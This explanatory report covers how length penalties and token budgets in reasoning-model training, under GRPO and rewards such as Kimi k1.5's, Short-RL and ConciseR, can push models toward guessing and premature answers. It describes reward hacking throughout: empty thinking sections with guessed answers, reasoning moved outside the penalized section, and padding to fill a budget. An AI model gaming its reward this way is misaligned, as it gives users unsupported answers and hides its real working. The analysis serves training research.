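# How length penalties and token budgets lead reasoning models to guess and answer too early

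## How reasoning models are rewarded for brevity, and when guessing pays

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the trace for a hard mathematics problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Many models put the trace between an opening and a closing tag, in a thinking section that comes before the visible answer.

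Developers build these models largely with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring responses more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the working between designated tags. Neither reward depended on the length or content of the working. Responses still grew steadily longer during training, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

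Long reasoning traces are expensive, so developers have begun to reward brevity as well as correctness. Some add a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the response gets longer. Others set a token budget, a target or ceiling on the number of tokens, and reward the model for keeping to it. Either method can backfire by encouraging guesses, because when a long attempt at a question will probably fail anyway, a model can earn a higher average reward by answering at once.

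### Why developers want shorter traces

Shorter reasoning is cheaper to generate. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) points out that the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates each new token to the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length, and that even a large company may run a reasoning model at a loss. Longer outputs also keep users waiting and add to carbon emissions.

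On the hard problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro used an average of 24,700 tokens when it was right and 63,000 when it was wrong. GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, averaged 18,200 when right and 62,100 when wrong.

Much of this text comes after the model has reached its answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), an early study of overthinking, counted how many times a single response arrived at an explicit answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first open reasoning models, gave two to four solutions in 76% to 80% of its responses, and one response contained 13. Repeated solutions were more common on easier test sets. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first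 reaching their final answer.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how early a model settles on its answer. They cut a reasoning trace off after each sentence, forced the model to answer immediately, and recorded when the answer changed. With Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the forced answer before any reasoning was the same as at every later point in the trace. In an example from *DoubtLess* (2026), the model reaches the answer after about a thousand tokens and then repeats the same check again and again. But on the graph problems in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026), models seldom went on for long after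 reaching the correct answer, though self-checking still took up a substantial share of their traces.

All of these counts measure waste in hindsight, because only the finished trace shows where the answer last changed. Min and colleagues tested a published rule that stops generation once consecutive trial answers agree. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it removed 82% of the tokens, but average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 58.0% to 35.1%. Their own rule, which also waits until the reasoning steps begin to repeat each other, removed 36% of the tokens, with accuracy at 60.2%. So some tokens can be removed without lowering accuracy, but considerably fewer than the raw counts suggest.

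Zhu and Li (2025) conclude in their survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, that the best length of reasoning depends on the task. Arora and Zanette want a model to use a few hundred tokens on a school word problem and thousands on an AIME problem, where it needs them.

### GRPO and the group comparison

Most of the training experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek-AI later used for R1-Zero. It works as follows for each training question.

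1. The current model writes a group of responses to the question. Each is an attempt (papers say "rollout"). DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero.
2. A program gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage: it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. In symbols, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
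4. Every token of the attempt receives that same advantage. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a further penalty holds the model close to a reference version of itself.

Step 3 is group normalization. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87 and the others −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this bias: when nearly all attempts in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess that is the only right attempt at a hard question gets the same +3.87 as a sound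 derivation would. When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO can change the length of responses even when the reward has no length term. *Cliff* (2026) shows that because advantages within a group sum to zero, the net pressure is to lengthen responses when right attempts are longer on average than wrong ones, and to shorten them when right attempts are shorter. This would fit the growth of R1-Zero's traces. In the figures above for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, wrong attempts are about three times as long as right ones. But those averages mix problems of different difficulty, and the derivation applies within one question at a time, so they don't establish that plain GRPO would now shorten traces.

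### Three ways to put length into the reward

*SmartThinker* (2026) observes that most methods that use GRPO to shorten reasoning combine an accuracy reward with a weighted length reward. Kimi k1.5 was an early model trained with a length penalty, and Arora and Zanette cite its technical report as concurrent with their own work. The methods differ mainly in which attempts the length term applies to. In the formulas below, c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, L is the length of the attempt in tokens, Lmax is the maximum length allowed in training, and λ sets the weight of brevity.

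The plainest form is a penalty on every attempt:

r = c − λL/Lmax

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) include this reward among those they compare in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, with λ = 0.3. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has a version with a weight of 0.5. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, set the weight to 1 in a reward they built to study the effects of length pressure.

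A correct-only penalty leaves wrong answers at zero, whatever their length:

r = c(1 − λL/Lmax)

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) writes this reward with a single factor γ in place of λ/Lmax, so that a right answer earns 1 − γL. The factor has to be small because a right answer scores below a wrong one if γL exceeds 1. Arora and Zanette prevent this by comparing an attempt's length with the lengths of the correct attempts at the same question, mapping the result to a value between 0 and 1, and giving it a weight below 1. A right answer then always scores above a wrong one. A long trace on a hard question also loses no more than a long trace on an easy one, since each is compared only with correct attempts at the same question.

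The third form rewards closeness to a budget B:

r = c − λ|L − B|/Lmax

In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to follow a length stated in the user's prompt, rewarding it for accuracy and for keeping to that length. Companies have adopted the idea. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes adding an instruction to think for at most N tokens, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. Training used a reward for hitting N for about 300 steps, then a reward for staying under N for about 100 steps, to cut the length further where possible.

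### When a guess beats the work

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows which behaviour the first two forms favour. If λ is 0.3 and Lmax is 16,000 tokens, the length penalty for 8,000 tokens of work is 0.3 × 8,000/16,000 = 0.15. A guess uses so few tokens that its penalty is about zero. On a hard question, guessing succeeds 5% of the time and working through the problem succeeds 15% of the time. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and working through this particular question raises that only to 28%. The last two columns give the average reward.

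| Question | What the model does | Chance of success | Penalty on every attempt | Correct-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Guesses | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard | Works for 8,000 tokens | 15% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Four options | Guesses | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four options | Works for 8,000 tokens | 28% | 0.13 | 0.24 |

On the hard question, working through the problem triples the chance of success, but guessing still earns a higher expected reward when the length penalty applies to every attempt. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, working through the problem earns more. On the four-option question, guessing earns more under both penalties, though only by about 0.01 under the correct-only penalty.

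The general rule for a penalty on every attempt is that work pays only if the gain in success exceeds the length cost:

p(work) − p(guess) > λ(L(work) − L(guess))/Lmax

With these settings, each thousand tokens must raise the chance of success by about 1.9 percentage points to offset the length penalty, however hard the question is. An 8,000-token trace must therefore add 15 points. A model that guesses right 5% of the time would have to reach 20% by reasoning at that length, and one that guesses right 25% of the time would have to reach 40%. With the weight of 1 that He and colleagues used, the same trace would have to add 50 points.

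When the penalty applies only to correct answers, working on a question yields more reward than guessing only if it raises the chance of success by a factor of more than 1/(1 − 0.15), or about 1.18. The chance must rise from 5% to just under 6% on the hard question, and from 25% to over 29% on the four-option one. Correct-only penalties therefore discourage work very little on questions where guesses almost never succeed, but they protect much less against guessing on questions with few possible answers, where a guess already gets a fair amount of reward on average.

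Under a token budget, whether guessing or working earns the higher reward depends on the budget's size. With B at 8,000 tokens, a bare guess on the hard question averages −0.10 and the work averages 0.15, so guessing early no longer earns the higher reward. With B at 1,000 tokens, the guess averages 0.03 and the 8,000 tokens of work average 0.02. A generous budget can also encourage padding. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model rewarded for approaching a prescribed token count can fill the budget with repetition. On the four-option question, a guess followed by 8,000 tokens of padding would average 0.25, against 0.28 for real work.

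Averages don't show the effect of group normalization. When every attempt in a group is wrong, a correct-only penalty gives them all zero reward, and the group has no effect. If the penalty applies to every attempt, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges those differences. Four wrong attempts of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens receive advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The penalty weight λ cancels in the division, so a λ of 0.003 gives the same advantages as 0.3. Lee and colleagues prove the simplest case, in which a group has two wrong attempts of unequal length and each advantage has a size of exactly 1.

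Groups with no right answer are common on hard questions. In groups of sixteen, about 7% have none if each attempt succeeds 15% of the time, and 44% have none if each succeeds 5% of the time. As a model shifts from working through hard questions to guessing, its success rate falls, so more groups favour the shortest attempt regardless of its content.

Training does not always produce the behavior these calculations predict. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward given only for right answers with the same reward given for all answers. The correct-only version led to higher accuracy, as one would expect, and, less obviously, to shorter responses. The paper's explanation is that once wrong answers could earn the length reward, short wrong attempts and long right ones scored about the same, which weakened the pressure to shorten the right ones. He et al. saw something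 similar when they trained Qwen3-4B with a length penalty on every attempt. Responses first became shorter and then longer again, mainly because the wrong ones grew. They conjecture that the penalty gives the model no reason to keep the steps that make progress, so with further training it loses the ability to finish a solution.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, however, reports that a length penalty on every attempt worked "surprisingly well" for a 7-billion-parameter model on Flawed Fictions, even though guessing should be most tempting on a task like this one, with only two possible answers. The paper suggests that such a penalty may suit short predictions but would be hard to balance for long-form writing. The result may also depend on how long the traces were relative to the maximum, since the formula penalizes short traces only slightly.

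### The failures

Guessing means giving a final answer with little or no reasoning that could support it. Length alone does not show whether a model guessed. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, on a model that generates queries, describes two short responses, one short because the user's intent is obvious and the other because the model guessed a popular query without using the input. A plain length penalty rewards both equally. Telling them apart requires checking the quality of the answers, preferably on questions where a guess seldom succeeds.

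An answer is premature if more reasoning would have raised the model's chance of being right. A guess on the hard question above is premature, and it loses two of every three right answers that working through the problem would have found. A guess on the four-option question lowers accuracy by three points but saves 8,000 tokens, which some developers would accept. A model can also answer prematurely without guessing, if it reasons for thousands of tokens but stops a few hundred short of finding a mistake.

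The effect of a model skipping checks on its own result is hard to judge because most checks achieve nothing. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, examined 1,000 traces of Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics questions and found that 1.8% of the passages in which the model began to doubt itself turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41% the answer was right before and after, and in most of the rest it stayed wrong. A length penalty does not distinguish between the 1.8% and the 41%. Vitenko did not use a length penalty; he suppressed doubt by altering the model's internal activations at paragraph breaks. On easy school problems this reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 points. On competition problems it reduced accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size he tried, up to 235 billion parameters.

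A model can also move its reasoning out of the section that L counts. Lee and colleagues define L as the number of chain-of-thought tokens, while Arora and Zanette count the whole response. If L includes only the thinking section, a model can close that section early and write its working in the visible answer without penalty. In the worked example, under a penalty on every attempt, spending 8,000 tokens on the hard question would then earn an average reward of 0.15 instead of zero. Measured thinking falls, but the user may wait just as long.

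Length collapse is a sudden fall during training in both response length and accuracy. Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed when the mean number of reasoning tokens drops below a threshold (500 for MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition-style problems) and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps or more. The test includes accuracy because developers want responses to get shorter if accuracy holds steady. Responses can also shrink without a length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO with no length term, and attributes this to the model learning that terse answers were enough to collect the reward. An experimenter therefore needs a second run without the penalty to show that the penalty caused a collapse.

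## Answers with no reasoning: Kimi k1.5's length reward and its reproductions

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published one of the earliest length rewards in January 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi k1.5*, describes how responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose with length, but long responses took a lot of compute to generate, so the team added a reward for shorter ones. Other researchers have since tried that reward, or a similar one, on open models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. In several of those runs, the models stopped reasoning almost entirely.

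### How the Kimi reward ranks attempts

The Kimi reward places each attempt on a scale between the shortest and the longest attempt at the same question:

s = 0.5 − (L − Lshortest)/(Llongest − Lshortest)

The shortest attempt therefore has a score of 0.5 and the longest −0.5. A right answer receives s as its length reward. A wrong answer receives s if s is negative and zero otherwise. If all attempts have the same length, their length rewards are zero. The team multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0. With a weight of 1, a group of four attempts might receive the following rewards.

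| Length in tokens | Answer | s | Length reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4,000 | Right | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 6,000 | Wrong | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 8,000 | Right | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Kimi k1.5's length reward gives a wrong answer no bonus for being short, but it can subtract up to half a point if the answer is long. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) presents this formula alongside Arora and Zanette's, whose length term applies only to correct attempts.

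The penalty for a long failure can make guessing the better policy. On the hard question from the previous section, a guess succeeds 5% of the time and an 8,000-token attempt succeeds 15% of the time. If the guess is the shortest attempt in its group and the long attempt is the longest, then with a length-reward weight of w, the guess earns 0.05 × (1 + 0.5w) on average and the long attempt earns 0.15 − 0.5w. Guessing earns more once w exceeds about 0.19. At a weight of 1, the long attempt would have to succeed more than 57.5% of the time to earn more than the guess.

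The scale also favors shorter responses no matter how short they already are. Four attempts of 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens would get exactly the scores in the table. The longest correct response in a group still loses half a point, and the shortest still gains half a point.

The Kimi team first trained without the length reward, because they had found in preliminary experiments that it "may slow down training during the initial phases", and then applied a constant length penalty for the rest of the run. To make a separate short-answer model, they took a model that had finished ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the length penalty and a much lower limit on response length. That model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, against 77.5% for the long-reasoning version. On the easier MATH-500, the scores were 94.6% and 96.2% respectively. The second phase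 changed the limit as well as the reward, so both may have contributed to the 17-point loss on AIME.

As another precaution, the team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from the training set because a model can get credit on them through faulty reasoning. They then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining questions without any reasoning, and dropped a question if any of eight guesses was right. This would have removed most of the questions that are easiest to guess. A question that a model guesses correctly 25% of the time would be dropped about 90% of the time, and one with a 5% guess rate about a third of the time.

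### The reward from the first step

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tried the reward without the delay. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no prior reasoning training, on logic puzzles for three passes through the data, with the reward weighted at 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Responses quickly became very short, and the researchers report that changing the weight did not fix the problem.

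They then compared three rewards, at a weight of 1, on the puzzles and in three published recipes for training on mathematics. One recipe, DeepScaleR, starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already reasons at length, and the other two start from Qwen2.5-7B. In the results below, accuracy is the average over each setting's test sets, and length is the average at the end of training. Short-RL is their own method.

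| Setting | Ordinary reward | Kimi reward from the start | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 9%, 33 tokens | 93%, 535 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens | 0%, 9 tokens | 48.0%, 1,700 tokens |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 43.0%, 840 tokens | 0%, 8 tokens | 42.9%, 670 tokens |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 tokens | 0.1%, 9 tokens | 43.9%, 620 tokens |

The model trained with the Kimi reward seems to have guessed on the puzzles. In these puzzles each character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out which is which. The model solved 21% of the two-character puzzles and 8% of the five-character ones, while blind guessing would solve 25% and about 3%. With six or more characters it solved 1% to 3%. The model trained with the ordinary reward solved 82% of the two-character puzzles, 81% of the five-character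 ones and about 70% of those with six or more.

All three models scored zero on MATH-500, which is worse than guessing. Many of its questions have small whole-number answers, so a model that guessed every time should get a few right. The recipes required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between tags, and eight or nine tokens would barely be enough for the tags, so most of these responses probably contained no usable answer.

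This happened even though a right answer in the required format earned 3 points in the mathematics runs and the length reward could add or subtract only 0.5, so a short wrong answer could not outscore a right one. But a model that still gets most questions wrong produces many groups of attempts with no right answer, and in those groups normalization can magnify even a small length term. The collapse is also hard to reverse, because the model learns nothing from a group of equally short wrong attempts.

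As a further explanation, Yuan and colleagues propose that the reward narrows the range of solutions the model tries. With the reward weighted at 0.1, they found that the diversity of the model's outputs fell gradually over one pass through the data. They measured diversity every 50 steps, averaging measures of meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure. They attribute the decline to the reward formula, which penalizes long wrong attempts more than short wrong ones and always favors the shortest response.

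These runs suggest that the formula is risky, but they are not evidence that Kimi k1.5 itself guesses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the Kimi team introduced the reward late. They say this was for stability and convergence, which is a stronger claim than the Kimi report makes. The training algorithms also differ. Kimi's subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, whereas the three mathematics recipes used GRPO, which does both.

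Short-RL changes the reward in three ways.

1. Only right answers receive a length reward, and the shortest and longest lengths on the scale come from the right answers alone.
2. A right answer within a set distance of the shortest right answer gets the full 0.5. The distance was 200 tokens for the puzzles and 50 to 100 for mathematics.
3. The length reward switches off for any batch whose accuracy falls more than a few points below the best batch so far. The margin was 5 points in three settings and 2 in the fourth.

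The first change removes the penalty for long wrong answers, but it would not have been enough on its own. Arora and Zanette's reward also applies only to right answers, and in the same four settings it lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points compared with the ordinary reward, even with the best of the several weights Yuan and colleagues tried. When Yuan and colleagues made their first two changes but not the third, accuracy on the puzzles was unstable during training. Leaving the length reward on regardless of accuracy produced shorter responses and worse results.

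The second change adds a point below which shorter responses earn no extra reward, which the original scale lacked. When Yuan and colleagues set the distance to zero, accuracy fell. Distances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens all worked well.

Over all of training, Short-RL reduced average response length by 40% on the puzzles and by 33%, 11% and 21% in the three mathematics settings. The 14-point gain in accuracy on the puzzles is surprising for a reward meant only to save tokens. Accuracy in mathematics changed by only a point or two, which could easily be noise, since one of the five test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. Yuan and colleagues note that both thresholds need tuning for each task, and they warn against using the method for work such as creative writing, which has no short, definite answer.

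### Empty thinking sections in ConciseR

A team at Tencent ran into the same problem with a different method, ConciseR. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Song and Zheng (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for accuracy alone, then added a length reward in a second stage, so they had already taken the Kimi team's precaution of waiting.

Their first designs for the second stage compared the lengths of attempts within a group and rewarded the shorter ones more. The model responded by leaving the think tags empty and putting a guess in the answer tags. Song and Zheng describe this in a single paragraph and don't report how many responses had no reasoning, how early in the stage this started or how far accuracy fell.

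They print two formulas for these designs. One already had a safeguard, since attempts received a length reward only if every attempt at the question was right. The other, as printed, gives the length term to the wrong answers and nothing to the right ones. If they ran it that way, it directly rewarded short wrong answers, but the two cases may have been swapped in typesetting.

The replacement keeps the all-right condition and measures length against the maximum the model may use:

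r = c + λ(1 − L/Lmax) if every attempt at the question is right, and r = c otherwise

A correct answer thus gets a small bonus for the context it leaves unused. Lmax was 3,072 tokens and λ was 0.000002. The bonus applies only if all 32 attempts at a question succeed. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, this happens in only 3% of groups. At a solve rate of 99%, it happens in 72%. The length reward therefore acts almost entirely on questions the model already solves nearly every time.

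On paper, however, the replacement should behave exactly like the first of the two failed designs. When every attempt is right, only length separates the rewards, and its scale cancels in group normalization. Three right attempts of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens receive advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22 under either formula. The difference may come from a small constant that implementations of GRPO usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is 0.000001 and λ is 0.000002 in both designs, the shortest of these attempts gets +0.55 under the old formula and +0.26 under the new one. For attempts of 10, 20 and 30 tokens, the old formula still gives +0.55, but the new one gives less than +0.01. The pressure to shorten would then fade as responses became uniformly short. If this conjecture is right, the safety of the replacement depends as much on a tiny λ as on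 the change of formula.

The second stage shortened responses by 20% to 23% on each of five mathematics test sets. Average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.1%. It rose from 73.9% to 76.7% on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, and stayed at 83.0% on MATH-500. The model also kept checking its work. Song and Zheng counted words associated with verification and found that the model wrote Python code to check results more often than before, but used "re-check" and similar words somewhat less often. They claim only that the new reward avoids the guessing "to some extent".

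### Training questions that need no reasoning

Even a reward that never pays for a wrong answer can teach a model to skip its thinking section, if the training questions are easy enough. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Wrong answers earned zero. Right answers earned:

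r = 1 + α/L^γ

This Powered Length Penalty is a bonus that shrinks as the answer gets longer. With α at 4 and γ at 0.5, shortening a correct answer from 400 tokens to 200 raises its reward by 0.083, while shortening one from 10,000 to 8,000 raises it by only 0.005. The formula needs no separate measure of difficulty, because hard questions produce long answers and the bonus varies little among long answers.

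Before training, every response had a thinking section. Afterwards, the section appeared in 26 of 1,319 responses to GSM8K and 162 of 500 responses to MATH-500, but in all 30 responses to AIME 2024. Ling and colleagues had not expected this, and took it as a sign that the model could identify which questions were simple enough to answer directly, which was what they wanted. They also say the 7-billion-parameter model shortened its responses far more than the smaller one did because GSM8K was too easy for it, so it could cut its reasoning by 90% and still get the answer right. Its responses to the harder test sets became shorter too.

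Their results mostly support the favorable reading.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Before training | After, α = 4 | After, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 90.1%, 218 tokens | 87.6%, 133 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens | 78.9%, 816 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens | 42.3%, 7,242 tokens |

At the moderate setting, the model used 87% fewer tokens and lost 2.5 points on GSM8K, while its AIME score held up. At the strongest setting, it lost 5 points on GSM8K but more than 12 on each of the two competition sets, which were not in the training data. The model had learned to answer briefly on word problems, and it did the same on problems that needed more reasoning, answering them too early. A developer who tested only on the training distribution would have seen the 5-point loss.

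The missing thinking sections differ from ConciseR's empty ones. In an example from Ling and colleagues, the trained model adds two sums of money, subtracts the total from the target and gives the answer in 54 tokens, without a thinking section. That is enough working for the question, and it is in the visible answer. Reasoning can also move there when a penalty counts only the thinking section.

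Ling and colleagues first tried GRPO. When every attempt was right, dividing by the standard deviation magnified the length differences, so responses shortened very fast and training favored brevity over accuracy. They switched to RLOO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

### Length penalties in released models

Developers have also used length penalties in much larger models, though they publish fewer details. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists three rewards for reasoning and agent tasks: an outcome reward, a length penalty, and a reward for consistent language. It also gives a version of GRPO in which the advantage is an attempt's reward minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation. With that formula, a small length penalty stays small even when every answer in the group is wrong, which removes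 one of the likely causes of collapse in the smaller experiments.

Summaries of the technical report on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's early 2026 model, describe a method called Toggle, which alternates between training with and without a token budget. It is meant to keep the model from getting so used to short responses that it can no longer benefit from longer reasoning. According to the summaries, Toggle reduced output tokens by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

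DeepSeek-AI also trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty to test longer reasoning. The company reports that Speciale matched Gemini 3.0 Pro and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the standard model performed comparably to GPT-5. DeepSeek (2025) described the standard model as balancing reasoning against length and warned that Speciale used more tokens. The lighter penalty may account for only part of the difference, because Speciale also trained only on reasoning data, and DeepSeek-AI added a dataset and a reward method for mathematical proofs.

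## Collapse during training: eleven length rewards compared

The collapses in the previous section came from teams that used different models, training questions and algorithms, so it is hard to tell which part of each reward caused them. Lee and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with eleven rewards and kept everything else the same. They conclude that the main cause of collapse is a length penalty on wrong answers, which group normalization magnifies. Normalization does magnify small differences in length, but most of the reward formulas in their paper don't penalize long wrong answers, and the bonus for short right answers would explain their results about as well.

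### Eleven rewards on one model

Each run lasted 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per question and at most 8,192 tokens of thinking per attempt. Lee and colleagues took four of the rewards from published work and designed seven variants. Several of the variants have this form:

r = c + 0.3c(1 − L/Lmax) − β(1 − c)(1 − L/Lmax)

The term weighted 0.3 rewards short right answers, and the term weighted β applies to wrong ones. When β is zero, only right answers earn a length reward, as in Short-RL. L counts only the tokens in the reasoning trace. An attempt also earns a point if it has valid think tags and a boxed final answer.

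The team tried β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and ran the correct-only version (β = 0) twice with different random seeds. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens per response. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens per response.

| Step | Correct-only, run 1 | Correct-only, run 2 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
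| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

By the criterion in the first section, all three runs with a nonzero β and one of the two correct-only runs collapsed. Lee and colleagues call the other correct-only run stable, but its accuracy fell on harder test sets, from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems.

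These collapses were milder than the ones Yuan and colleagues saw, where models wrote eight or nine tokens and scored zero. A model that still solves about 60% of MATH-500 with several hundred tokens is answering some questions too early, but it is not guessing on most of them.

Part of the fall in length may also come from reasoning moving into the visible answer. The criterion for collapse requires fewer than 500 reasoning tokens, while the table counts all tokens. Lee and colleagues mark the start of collapse for β = 0.01 at step 600, when responses still averaged 1,598 tokens. If fewer than 500 of those were reasoning, the model wrote over a thousand tokens, on average, outside its thinking section.

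The paper's early-warning sign also suggests that the models in the collapsing runs were skipping reasoning in many attempts. About 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half of the groups in those runs had 16 identical rewards. Under the printed formula with a nonzero β, that can happen only if every attempt in the group has the same number of reasoning tokens, which is very unlikely unless the number is zero. This is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't count empty thinking sections.

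### How the penalty weight cancels out

As the first section showed, the penalty weight λ cancels when every attempt in a group is wrong. Under the reward c − λL/Lmax, four wrong attempts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The scale of the lengths cancels too, so attempts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 tokens would get the same advantages.

One right answer in the group shrinks the gaps between the wrong attempts. If the 4,000-token attempt is right, λ is 0.3 and the maximum is 8,000 tokens, the right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and the three wrong ones get −0.48, −0.58 and −0.67. The gap between the wrong attempts of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens is 0.19, compared with 1.79 in the all-wrong group. With λ at 0.003, it is only 0.002. So λ controls the strength of the length penalty, as the developer intended, only when a group contains both right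 and wrong answers.

The weight also cancels when every attempt is right, as the ConciseR example in the previous section showed. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive this in *APR* for a penalty that applies only to correct attempts and counts the tokens a model writes after it first reaches its final answer. To avoid this, they train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

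The weight can still matter over a whole training run. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO, a penalty of 0.0002 per token led to 4.0% higher accuracy and slightly longer responses than a penalty of 0.0005. Mixed groups would explain this, since the average surplus of 1,400 tokens takes 0.28 off the reward for a right answer at the lower weight and 0.70 at the higher one. DAPO reached a given response length in far fewer steps than GRPO, but the team credits that speed to DAPO's own penalty for overlong responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the uniform groups.

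Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, derive the cancellation for both all-right and all-wrong groups. (Their method is unrelated to GRPO-LEAD, one of the published rewards that Lee and colleagues tested.) They normalize the correctness and length rewards separately before weighting and adding them. The length weight adjusts during training and settled near 0.07 in their runs. In the all-wrong group above, that weight would shrink the largest advantage from 1.34 to about 0.09.

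LEAD also sets a separate target length for each question, the average length of the correct attempts, and lowers the reward for attempts longer or shorter than the target. Over three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, LEAD averaged 52.9% accuracy on five mathematics test sets, against 47.8% for GRPO with a fixed length reward and 51.9% for the untrained model. LEAD's responses averaged about 3,600 tokens and GRPO's about 2,100, so part of LEAD's advantage may come from shortening responses less. At 7 billion parameters, LEAD scored 65.2%, three points below the untrained model, and GRPO scored 59.3%.

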